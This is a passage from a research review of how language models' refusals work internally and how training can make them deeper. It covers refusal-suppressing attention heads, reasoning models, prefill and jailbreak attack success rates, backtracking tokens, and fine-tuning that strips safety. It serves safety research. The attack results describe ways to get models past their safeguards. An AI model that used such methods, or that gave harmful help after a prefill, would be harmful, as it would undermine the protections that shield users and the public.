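The check is partly circular, because the researchers labelled the heads by their effect on attack success and then measured attack success again. A related method has a better control. It strengthens both kinds of head in separate runs and uses the difference to steer the model. This lowered the JailbreakBench rate from 26% to 11% with the selected heads, but only to 24% with random ones. So the selected heads matter, and the evidence for them is clearer than for the continuation neurons in Kim and colleagues' study, which seemed to suppress refusal in general.

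On this account, registering harm is not enough to stop a reply, because at every token the safety heads compete with other heads that promote continuing. Deng and colleagues also found that safety heads do different jobs in different models. They seem to help Llama-2 recognise harm, but to help Qwen2.5 7B refuse. Like Zhao and colleagues, they asked each model whether requests could cause harm. Switching off Llama-2's safety heads reduced the share of harmful requests it identified from 89.0% to 51.5%. Switching off Qwen's left the share at 97.1%, while strengthening them fivefold lowered it to 44.6%, apparently because the model became so inclined to refuse that it no longer answered the question properly.

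The cause of continuing a harmful reply may therefore differ between models. This evidence covers one kind of attack on two models, with replies of at most 32 tokens. The study reports no breakdown by position, so we can't tell whether continuation heads become less active at the end of a sentence. If they do, that would be a concrete mechanism for the boundary effect.

### A signal that has to last

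*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) provides evidence that a momentary harmfulness signal is not enough to make a model refuse. The study used Sarvam-30B, an open-weight model for English and major Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before answering. Models of this kind often refuse a request in English but comply with it in another language. Sarvam seemed to register the harm in all six languages tested, since its harmfulness direction was nearly the same in each, with a cosine of about 0.9 between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers. The change in the model's state that accompanied a refusal came mainly in the late layers and was almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction.

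The researchers first added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 during a single pass through the model, the computation that produces one token. According to the lens-style reading, this made a refusal word about 5.5 times as likely at that layer, but only about 1.9 times as likely four layers later. At the output, a refusal word was less likely than without the change, so the effect had disappeared before it could influence the next token.

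They then added the direction again at every token the model generated. In the Indian languages, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. With a random direction of the same size, it refused about 13% of the harmful requests. Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model builds a refusal over many tokens rather than deriving it from the harm in a single pass.

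The two tests are not directly comparable, because the single-pass test measures the probability that the next token is a refusal word, while the repeated test evaluates the finished reply. This model reasons before it answers, so a refusal word may have been unlikely to come next whether or not the model had registered the harm. A fairer test would add the direction at one token and then let the model finish its reply.

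Repetition also increases the total amount of steering, but the total is probably not all that matters. When Kwon halved the strength of the harmfulness direction across the whole window in Qwen2.5 1.5B, refusals fell to zero. Adding it at every other token restored just 1% at normal strength and 48% at double strength. Steering seems to cause refusal only when the signal is strong enough at individual tokens and present at enough of them.

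Kompella and Mahajan also found an attention component in Sarvam's last layer that worked against refusal. Halving its output restored refusals for 54% of the harmful requests that the model had answered, with little loss of fluency. Doubling the output of a component that promoted refusal damaged the text much more. This fits the idea that heads compete, and that models refuse more readily when something weakens the pressure to continue. But the experiments on generation over time cover only one model, and the second model in the study does not write out its reasoning.

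These results make it less plausible that a sentence end alone could trigger a refusal. If the model has to sustain the harmfulness signal over many tokens to refuse, a brief rise at a full stop would usually fade too soon. An experiment could test this by adding the direction only at full stops, then at the same number of mid-sentence tokens, and comparing how often the model refuses.

### Does punctuation collect the evidence?

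A full stop could still matter if the model stores a summary of the sentence there. The harmfulness signal might then be stronger at the full stop than at the words before it, and the model could use that signal when choosing the next token.

Models do sometimes store information about earlier text at punctuation marks. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) studies how models track positive and negative feeling in short stories. Commas and full stops carried this information although they express no feeling, and altering the model's states at the punctuation could have as much effect as altering them at the preceding phrases. The model also relied more on full stops when the relevant phrase was further back. Changing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases when there was no extra text in between, and 1.15 times the effect when there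 were 22 extra tokens. If harmfulness behaves like sentiment, full stops should become more important as a reply gets longer.

However, determiners such as "the" also store context. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, trained a system to reconstruct the preceding text from the model's state at one token. It worked best on punctuation and determiners, and worst on nouns. If stored context were enough to produce refusals, they should be about as common after "the" as after a full stop. But "the" is one of the hardest places to start a refusal, because the sentence now needs a noun.

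The same study removed different kinds of tokens from test questions. Removing punctuation lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU only from 0.430 to 0.419, while removing common function words lowered it to 0.365. Removing punctuation had a larger effect on a test that required the model to find facts in long texts, lowering accuracy from 0.388 to 0.359. Text without punctuation is unlike most of what a model has seen in training, so some of the loss may come from that unfamiliarity rather than from missing summaries.

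*SepLLM* (2024) shows that separators can carry much more information if a model has no alternative. In one version, the researchers trained a model from scratch so that each token could attend only to its near neighbours, the first tokens of the text and the separators. The model therefore had to pass information about earlier segments through the punctuation. Ordinary chat models don't have to do this because they can attend to any earlier word.

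Models vary widely in how much they rely on punctuation. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models to answer logic questions and then set their internal states at chosen tokens to zero. In GPT-2, an early small model, full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for correct answers in five of the twelve layers. This was true of one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model, and of no layers in Gemma. Even the GPT-2 result is partly due to the prompts ending in a question mark, which is where the model forms its answer.

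Chauhan and colleagues also replaced the state at the first full stop with the state from a prompt with different facts. In DeepSeek, the answer followed the new facts about 60% of the time when the swap was at layer 4, compared with about 20% at most other layers. Gemma's answers hardly changed. If refusals depended on summaries at full stops, models like Gemma should show a much weaker boundary effect. Yet in the workshop study by Kim and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B corrected 87% of its harmful openings, more than any other model tested. This comparison is rough because the two Gemma models and the tasks differ, but it doesn't support the summary explanation.

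None of these studies measured harmfulness at punctuation. Zhang and colleagues' readings could supply this measurement, because they were taken at the last written token every 25 tokens, and some of those tokens will be full stops. If sentences average twenty tokens, about 3,000 of the 60,000 readings in their validation set should be at sentence ends. Probes should be more accurate there if the model gathers evidence of harm at full stops.

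A clearer signal at full stops would not by itself explain the low refusal rates in long replies, since models continue past dozens of full stops. The model would also have to use that signal strongly enough to outweigh the influence of the preceding text on the next token. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, removing the "new sentence" features prevented the refusal only when attention was free to change, so a full stop may affect refusal more by changing what the model attends to next than by the information stored there.

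## Does reasoning before the answer change when a model refuses?

Reasoning models write a long working text before they answer, with control tokens marking where it begins and ends. This gives a model hundreds or thousands of extra tokens in which to notice that a request is harmful, but they change the outcome less often than one might expect. The boundary where the answer starts, which ordinary replies lack, seems to matter more, because the push towards refusal words is strongest there.

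### How early the outcome is settled

Researchers can often predict whether a reasoning model will refuse before it has done any reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained probes on the internal states of four open-weight models at the first token of the reasoning. Given one request that the model refused and one that it answered, the probes picked out the refused one 84% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The first word of the reasoning itself predicted very little.

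This doesn't prove that the reasoning has no influence. Many requests are so clear-cut that any amount of reasoning would end the same way. Ri and colleagues therefore cut reasoning texts short and had the model write eight final answers from each shortened text. They measured disagreement among the answers as $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of refusals. This is 1 for an even split and 0 when all eight agree. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, roughly the value for a 95-to-5 split.

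Even when answers generated from the same shortened reasoning agree, the rest of the reasoning might have changed them. A more direct test compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off, using 32 answers per prompt in each setting. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where reasoning made a difference, three of the models complied more often with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused both more often.

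The reasoning can also look more deliberate than it is. In 15% to 34% of the texts, the model switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. But 71% to 92% of these switches had no statistically significant effect on the final answer, so a sentence expressing concern in the reasoning is poor evidence that the model is about to refuse.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied the minority of prompts where the reasoning decides the outcome. They chose prompts where different reasoning texts led to different outcomes, but answers written from the same text agreed. They then restarted two models after each sentence of the reasoning, ten times per sentence.

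In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence of reasoning often determined whether the model would comply. For one request, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 out of 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually as the reasoning went on. The DeepSeek model was trained to imitate a larger model's outputs and had no documented safety training, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to reason about safety rules. That could explain the difference, though the models also differ in size.

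For the distilled model, then, the opening of the reasoning works much like the opening words of an ordinary reply. The restarts all came at sentence ends, so we can't tell from them whether the outcome also shifts mid-sentence.

### The start of the answer

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, found that the refusal signal was not strong throughout the reasoning, as it might be if the outcome were settled early. They studied six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and took readings at six places: the start of the model's turn, the start of the reasoning, three points inside the reasoning, and just before the first word of the answer.

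At each place, they trained probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They also measured how strongly the model's state $h$ favoured refusal words over compliance words:

$$E(h) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(h)}.$$

Here $R$ is a list of words such as "Sorry" and "cannot", $C$ is a list of words such as "Sure" and "Here", and $z$ is each word's score based on the state. In every layer, attention and then the neurons (the "MLP" of the title) add to the state. The researchers call the resulting change in $E$ "refusal writing". They subtracted the average change for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones and summed the differences over all layers.

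Harmfulness remained readable at all six places. The signal was weakest inside the reasoning and recovered at the start of the answer, perhaps because reasoning tokens also carry a lot of other content. The neurons did little refusal writing at the three points inside the reasoning, but the median rose to 16.76 at the start of the answer. This is a very large jump, since each unit multiplies the ratio of refusal words to compliance words by about 2.7. Attention showed no comparable increase.

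With reasoning switched off, the neurons' figure at the start of the answer was still 13.94, so the jump depends on the answer boundary and doesn't require reasoning before it.

The low readings inside the reasoning are harder to interpret. Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement on two models with three other word lists, and the jump remained. But all four lists contain words that typically open an answer, and two of them came from the first eight tokens of the models' visible replies. A model is unlikely to write "Sorry" halfway through its reasoning, even if it is going to refuse. It could be moving towards a refusal using different words, for example by noting that a rule forbids the request. This would explain why a probe can predict the outcome from the first token of the reasoning even though the push towards refusal words appears only at the answer. Repeating the measurement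 with words typical of reasoning about a refusal would test this.

The same study compared 18 base models with their chat versions. Chat training increased the neurons' contribution to refusal in every pair but did not consistently make harmfulness easier to detect. It therefore seems mainly to strengthen the response to harm that the base models already register.

To test whether these signals affect behavior, Weng and colleagues paired harmful requests with similarly worded harmless ones. While the model processed the harmless request, they replaced the attention output in a few layers with the attention output from the harmful request, only at the position just before the reply or answer. In another run, they also reset the neurons in selected layers, mostly later ones, to their original output. The table shows how many of 100 harmless requests each model refused after these changes.

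| Model and mode | No change | Attention replaced | Attention replaced, neurons reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no reasoning | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, no reasoning | 29 | 29 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning | 23 | 21 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 12B, no reasoning | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Gemma 4 12B, reasoning | 8 | 9 | 8 |

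Without reasoning, the replacement made three of the four models refuse more often, and resetting the neurons undid most of the effect. This supports the idea that attention supplies information about harm, which the neurons then turn into refusal words. In a control on three models without reasoning, resetting the neurons removed 27% to 83% of the change in $E$, while resetting attention in the same layers removed at most 19%. It is less certain which layers are responsible, because resetting neurons in randomly chosen later layers also removed 30% to 84% of the change.

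When the models reasoned first, the replacement hardly affected what they wrote. In Qwen3 and Gemma 4, this is probably because the finished reasoning already indicates what the answer will be, and every token of the answer can attend to it. A refusal at the start of the answer may therefore mostly follow a decision already made in the reasoning. Qwen3.5 doesn't provide evidence about this explanation, because the replacement didn't change its behavior without reasoning either.

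### The refusal cliff

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) seems to report the reverse. The researchers used a probe to estimate at each token how likely a model was to refuse. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the estimate rose as the model worked through a harmful request and stayed high for most of the reasoning. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, where the model closes its reasoning. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff.

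The closing tokens are nearly identical in every reply, and the drop occurred for harmful requests but not for harmless ones. Yin and colleagues therefore suspected that attention was bringing in information from earlier in the text. They identified a small set of attention heads whose output lowered the refusal score. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. When they instead cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often.

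The two studies agree more than their main results suggest. Yin and colleagues found the cliff only in models that do badly on safety tests. Better-aligned models, including Phi and the Qwen3 thinking models, showed little or no drop, and sometimes a rise. Weng and colleagues tracked refusal writing through the reasoning only in Qwen models, and also found a rise. In both studies, the largest change comes where the reasoning ends and the answer begins, and its direction seems to depend on how well developers trained the model to refuse.

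They also partly agree about attention. In the chat models that Weng and colleagues measured, attention contributed about 1.2 times as much against refusal as for it. Attention heads that suppress refusal may therefore be common, and the neurons in better-aligned models may be strong enough to outweigh them.

The studies do differ about the reasoning itself, with one finding a high refusal score there and the other finding little written refusal. The probe's training data may explain the difference. Its examples of refusal came from a list of harmful requests and its examples of compliance from ordinary conversations, so it could have learned to detect harmfulness as much as refusal. A high score during the reasoning would then mean that the model still detected the harm, as Weng and colleagues also found. Taking both measurements on the same poorly aligned models would settle the question.

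### Harmful reasoning before a refusal

A refusal at the start of the answer can come too late, because the reasoning may already contain the harmful content. Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of Kimi-K2-Thinking, GLM-4.7 and models in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. In successful attacks, almost all the harmful content was typically in the reasoning, and the model often then refused in its answer. Such a refusal is a mid-response correction at the answer boundary, and its refusal distance is the whole length of the reasoning. Anyone running an open-weight model can read the reasoning, and the researchers found that its harmful parts were typically well organised. They do not report how often the late refusals occurred.

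GPT-OSS-120B was much harder to attack this way. Even when attackers could use all 23 kinds of generic prefill, they got harmful help on only 25% of requests. The model usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. When attackers left its reasoning empty and prefilled the answer, they got harmful help on at least 99% of requests. The two attacks supply text at different places, but the gap suggests that this model's refusals depend heavily on reasoning first.

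Qwen3-Next Thinking also resisted generic prefills better than most models. The most effective single kind succeeded for about 32% of requests. Prefills tailored to each model succeeded for 54.8% of requests to Qwen3-Next Thinking and 92.2% of requests to GPT-OSS-120B, and the researchers say they did little to optimise them. Reasoning can therefore help a model recover from a bad opening, but how much it helps depends on what the opening contains.

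### Correcting mistakes in mathematics

Models can recover from an arithmetic mistake early in a response. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then inserted an error, such as a misplaced decimal point, and the original model continued as though it had written the altered text itself.

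On school-level word problems, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 96.4% of the time without an inserted error and 89.3% of the time with one. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the three smallest models fell to between 9% and 12%. The ability to recover from an inserted error therefore varies greatly, but even models without special training in reasoning have it to some degree.

These figures count every right answer, however the model reached it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step in correct solutions and separated cases where the model openly corrected the error from cases where it continued as if the error were not there. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B.

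| Task | Ignored the error | Openly corrected it | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| All tasks | 45.3% | 26.9% | 27.8% |

The overall rate of open correction, 27%, is probably an overestimate. Two people who checked a sample judged that in many of the supposed corrections, the model had silently ignored the error. In mathematics, the model almost never said that anything was wrong. The closest equivalent in a harmful reply would be to drift into harmless content without saying so, and that seems to be rare after a prefill, at least in the small model Kwon checked.

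Neither study reports where in the text the repairs begin, but Jia and Mu do report where they placed the errors. The model followed 33.5% of the errors placed a quarter of the way through the solution and 22.5% of those placed three quarters of the way through, partly because a late error leaves fewer steps to affect. The corrections that Silver and colleagues quote all begin a new sentence, with words such as "Wait" or "However". Claude 3.5 Haiku also began its refusal with "However". A few chosen examples can't establish a pattern, but marking the position of every repair in these data could provide the missing baseline for testing whether refusals begin at sentence ends more often than other corrections do.

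It may be easier for a model to correct a mistake in a sum than to abandon a harmful answer, because it can check the sum against the original problem in the prompt. A harmful answer is consistent with what the user asked for, and only the model's safety training weighs against it. Correcting a sum also continues the task the user set, while refusing means abandoning it.

Training probably widens the gap. When developers reward a model for correct final answers, they also reward any repairs that lead to them. Models rarely get the same practice at stopping a harmful response during safety training, for the reasons Qi and colleagues gave.

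DeepSeek-R1 usually recovered from an error in its mathematical working, but the best single kind of prefill got harmful help from a later version of it for over 90% of requests. The two tests are very different, since the attack figure allows five attempts and counts harmful reasoning. Still, they suggest that being able to correct errors in mathematics does little to make a model stop giving a harmful answer.

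## Can a model be trained to stop at any token?

Training can teach a model to refuse after a harmful reply has begun, even in the middle of a sentence. The protection is weaker beyond the positions in the reply that the training examples cover, and a short period of ordinary fine-tuning can remove most of it.

### Harmful openings followed by refusals

A standard safety example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, so it doesn't train the model to stop an answer it has already started. To train this, Qi and colleagues took a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, kept only the first $k$ tokens of $h$, and put $r$ directly after them. If baking were forbidden, the response in one of these examples might read, "First, sift the flour and I cannot fulfill your request."

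They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

The first term gets smaller as the model gives the refusal a higher probability after $k$ harmful tokens. Those tokens are only context, so the model doesn't learn to write them. The second term uses harmless requests $x'$ with the answers $y'$ that the model gave before this training, to keep its everyday behavior the same. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and used 256 harmful examples. They set $k$ to zero half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and to a random number from 1 to 100 otherwise.

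Because $k$ does not depend on punctuation, most of the cuts fall inside sentences. The objective therefore covers stopping at any token, at least within the first hundred.

The table shows attack success rates on the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used throughout their study.

| Attack | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 5-token prefill | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10-token prefill | 51.5% | 2.9% |
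| 20-token prefill | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40-token prefill | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

All four prefills are within the trained range, so these results don't show what happens at greater depths. They also don't show where the refusals began, because the judge scored whole replies. A model that finished its sentence harmlessly before refusing would have passed.

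Each time the model sees one of these examples, it practises stopping at only one depth. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, published a month later, instead supervises the switch to a refusal at every position in the harmful answer. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) thus gets many more lessons from the same text. In simplified form, the loss for the switch is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log \pi_\theta(r_1 \mid x, h_{<t}),$$

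where $r_1$ is a word that opens a refusal. A harmful answer of 100 tokens gives 100 places to practise instead of one. This loss teaches the model only to begin refusing, so it has to accompany training on complete refusals.

### Discarding what the model has written

Both methods require the model to write ordinary words where grammar doesn't allow them. A special token avoids this problem because it has no grammatical role. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), a model that recognises its partial reply as unsafe writes a reset token and then starts a new reply. The unsafe text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write something safer. Once the new reply is complete, the software deletes the partial reply and the reset token.

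A training example consists of a harmful request, part of a harmful answer, the reset token and a refusal. As *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) explains, developers typically mask the harmful part, so that the loss covers only what follows it:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(\text{reset}, r \mid x, h_{\le k}).$$

This is the first term of Qi and colleagues' objective, with one extra token before the refusal. Developers often add a second stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies.

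*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* allows only one reset per reply. An earlier method added a backspace token that removed one token at a time and that models could use any number of times, but that method is harder to combine with standard training from human feedback. One reset seems to be enough, because the paper reports that the text after it is almost always safe.

The benefit of a reset depends on when the user sees the reply. A provider that waits for the complete reply can remove the harmful part before anyone reads it. If the provider streams the reply, the user may have read that part before the reset. People who run an open-weight model themselves can read the discarded text or block the reset token.

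Starting again is also wasteful when only one phrase in pages of text is toxic. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) instead trains a model to go back to any earlier point and replace the unsafe part. Operators can make these corrections more or less frequent for each safety policy, or turn them off. The model still has to rewrite the faulty passage, so *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* proposes a shorter signal, with one token for the type of violation and another for how far to go back.

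### Preferring earlier corrections

None of these objectives directly compares an early correction with a late one. Preference training can do this, because it uses pairs of replies to the same request and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. In a common version, direct preference optimisation, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

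where $y^w$ is the preferred reply, $y^l$ is the other reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training responds to the difference.

To train a model on when to refuse, a developer could pair a reply that refuses after 10 harmful tokens with one that has the same opening but refuses after 50. The first 10 tokens are identical, so their probabilities cancel inside the brackets. The loss therefore compares refusing after those 10 tokens with writing 40 more harmful tokens first, and doesn't reward the model for writing the harmful opening.

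*SAFER* (2025) applies a similar idea to the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In its basic training pairs, the preferred text gives a correct safety judgement and a suitable answer, while the rejected text gives an incorrect judgement and a bad answer. For harder requests, the preferred text starts with part of an incorrect judgement, switches to the correct one, and then answers. Because the correction comes before the answer begins, the method is useful against mistaken reasoning but provides only indirect evidence about stopping a harmful answer.

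### How far the protection reaches

Zhang and colleagues later tested a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with Qi and colleagues' method. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of training as inserting refusals within the first hundred tokens. The trained model refused about 90% of the time after a 100-token harmful prefill. After a 500-token prefill, it refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of requests, depending on the test set, while the ordinary model refused at most 1.3%. The effect of the training therefore carried over to replies about five times as long, although the model failed to refuse roughly half the time.

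They see this as an arms race, in which attackers can always supply more tokens than the training covered. Longer training examples might raise the limit, but the results don't show how quickly the amount of training needed would grow. The results also don't show whether the model could stop inside a sentence, because the test accepted a refusal anywhere in the next 50 tokens.

Training a model to stop helps less when an attack disguises the request. Zhang and colleagues tested four prompt attacks with 50 requests. On Llama 2, the training cut the average attack success rate from 47.0% to 12.0%. On Gemma 2, the average fell only from 76.5% to 62.5%, and the success rate of one attack that writes fluent jailbreak prompts rose from 92% to 94%. The training examples paired openly harmful requests with harmful text, so the models may not have learned to recognise harm in other settings.

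Depth also varies between models under a different kind of training. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to assess the user's intent, write "comply" or "refuse", and only then reply. One version rewarded the model on the last turn of a conversation if its label was correct and a reply followed. Another used a separate model to judge the reply. Neither version included examples of refusals after harmful text.

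To measure depth, the researchers forced the model to write "refuse", supplied the first $k$ tokens of a harmful reply after it, and let the model continue. Without the training, a few tokens removed most of the protection in both models. The training kept Llama much safer after short prefills, though it became gradually less safe as they got longer. Qwen3 gained little, and with longer prefills its trained and untrained versions behaved about the same. The test used only 104 requests, so small differences between the curves may be noise.

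Llama's gain is surprising, since nobody had trained it to recover from a harmful opening. It may have improved because the conversations used in training often drew harmful answers from it before training. Reward training could then make such answers less likely at every token, which rarely happens when a model refuses from the first word. But Qwen3 was at least as easy to attack before training, so this doesn't explain why only Llama gained much depth.

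The protection can also disappear quickly. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the deeply aligned Gemma model on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. After 50 steps, its refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. They suggest that ordinary instruction data trains the model to continue smoothly, whereas the safety training teaches it to break off.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both their trained Llama 2 model and the original on harmless data, and found that the trained model lost less safety. The two findings are consistent if their evaluation mostly reflects how often a model refuses a request from the start. A model could keep those refusals but lose its ability to recover from a long prefill. Anyone who adapts a deeply aligned model would therefore need to test it with prefills as well as ordinary requests.

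### Stopping inside a sentence

Kim and colleagues, who had found that unfinished requests delay refusals, made the most direct attempt to train a model to stop before the end of a sentence. They wanted the model to refuse immediately, even if the result was ungrammatical, which they called "abrupt refusal". They wrote 1,000 unfinished harmful requests, each ending in a comma, "for example" or "one way is", and paired each with a refusal. They then fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on these pairs using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

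The training worked well for the lead-in "one way is", making harmful answers less common and refusals earlier. It made little difference for "for example", even though that phrase was also in the training data. Of the lead-ins not used in training, only the numbered step improved clearly. Several others got slightly worse, with more harmful answers and later refusals. The model also improved more on complete questions than on the unfinished ones that the training targeted.

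Some of the small changes could be due to chance, since with 210 questions and a success rate of around 40%, sampling error is about 7 percentage points either way. But chance doesn't easily explain why one familiar lead-in improved so much while another hardly changed.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut. It could associate "One way is" with refusing because the phrase is distinctive, whereas "For example" appears in too much harmless text to be a good warning sign. This is plausible, but they don't describe any harmless requests in the training set. Both phrases led to a refusal every time in that set, so the difference must come from what the model had learned earlier.

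When Kim and colleagues gave Qwen3 4B the same kind of training, it refused sooner but gave harmful answers more often, and its writing got worse. Both changes in refusal behavior can happen together because refusal distance is measured only in replies that contain a refusal, so it can fall even when the model refuses less often. Kim and colleagues think the training clashed with Qwen's tendency to reinterpret a harmful request safely instead of declining it.

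The experiment's small scale is one possible reason for the poor transfer. The model saw a thousand examples three times each in batches of 16, which amounts to fewer than 200 updates. More requests and more lead-ins might have forced it to learn a general rule. Yet Qi and colleagues used only 256 harmful examples and got large gains against prefills, so a small training set doesn't always prevent a model from learning to recover.

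The objective seems a more likely cause. In Kim and colleagues' examples, the refusal starts at the first token of the reply, so the model learns to react to an unfinished request and gets no practice at noticing harm in its own words. Qi and colleagues' examples put harmful text before the refusal and vary its length, so a model can't rely on a particular phrase or position.

The training format may have made the problem worse. Each training example labels the request as an instruction and the refusal as a response, so the refusal begins a new section of text. Kim and colleagues appear to have run their main tests without a chat template. If they tested the fine-tuned model in the same way, it had to break off mid-sentence to refuse, although it had been trained only on refusals that began a new section.

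A better experiment would vary the number of examples and the objective separately. One group of models would train on 1,000 or 100,000 requests like Kim and colleagues', and another on the same numbers of harmful replies cut at random points inside sentences. Both groups would also need harmless requests with the same lead-ins. If only the larger sets worked, the main problem would be scale, whereas if 1,000 cut replies were enough, it would be the objective. The researchers should record the exact token at which each refusal starts, to distinguish models that stop inside sentences from models that have learned to write shorter ones.

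### Do later tokens get too little training?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation for shallow alignment in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They argue that safety training changes the early tokens of a reply but remains incomplete at later ones. They claim that gradients, which show how to adjust a model's weights to reduce the loss, are strong at early tokens and weaker at later ones, because later predictions depend on longer chains of earlier text and because early tokens influence everything that follows.

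Their theoretical argument has some weaknesses. The loss counts errors at every position equally. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, uses the same weights at every position, so an update based on an early token also changes later predictions. Attention also connects distant tokens directly, so the signal doesn't have to pass through every token in between.

Later tokens could receive a weak signal for a simpler reason, which is that an ordinary refusal is easy to predict after its first words. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, the loss pushes that token's score up in proportion to $1-p$. Suppose a model has yet to learn to refuse and gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, so that $1-p$ is 0.99. Once "I cannot" is in place, the next words might each have a probability of 0.99, which makes $1-p$ only 0.01.

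Evidence from Qi and colleagues fits this explanation. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 on harmful examples, both the gradients and the loss were largest at the first few tokens. Their recovery examples place a surprising refusal up to 100 tokens into the reply, and a few hundred of them were enough to change the model's behavior there. That result is hard to reconcile with a signal that inevitably fades with position.

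Bach and colleagues look for unfinished learning by counting "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the chat model does. In harmful contexts, they found about 45 at the first few positions and 35 from the fifteenth onwards, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless ones. These counts are hard to interpret because even a perfectly trained model would have base-favored tokens. Probabilities add up to one, so when safety training makes some tokens more likely, it must make others less likely than in the base model. The counts are also higher at early positions, where learning is supposed to be most complete, and Bach and colleagues have to explain this separately as competition between the two models' preferences.

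Their experiments are more useful than the counts. In one, while Llama 3.1 8B was writing, they lowered the score of each token that the base model favored more than the chat model did, in proportion to the difference. This exaggerates the changes that chat training made. After a four-token prefill, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. So chat training still made the harmful answer less likely after the prefill, but not by enough to prevent it.

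Bach and colleagues then trained this effect into the model, so that users wouldn't have to run two models at once. The new training penalises high scores for base-favored tokens in harmful contexts. It also makes the model imitate a teacher that exaggerates the difference between the chat and base models, which gives

$$z_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\,z_{\text{chat}} - 0.2\,z_{\text{base}},$$

where each $z$ is a set of token scores. The table shows how often prefill attacks succeeded.

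| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

The method clearly helps, but that doesn't prove the theory behind it, because moving a model further from its base version could improve safety regardless of what made the original training shallow. Bach and colleagues report a direct comparison with Qi and colleagues' recovery examples only on Llama 2, where the recovery examples worked almost as well, with an attack success rate of 0.8%. The simpler explanation, that ordinary training lacks examples of stopping, is enough to account for that result.

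The method also offers limited protection after further fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless instructions and then used the method to repair the damage. This restored the original refusals, bringing harmful answers to direct requests down to 1% or less. It did not make the refusals much deeper, since prefill attacks still succeeded 44.5% of the time, close to the 47.4% reported for the model before any fine-tuning.

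### Refusals that turn into harmful answers

A model can also begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* after they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a model for writing software, on 300 harmful programming examples. They gave the model 110 harmful requests and grouped the requests by how likely it was to open with a refusal.

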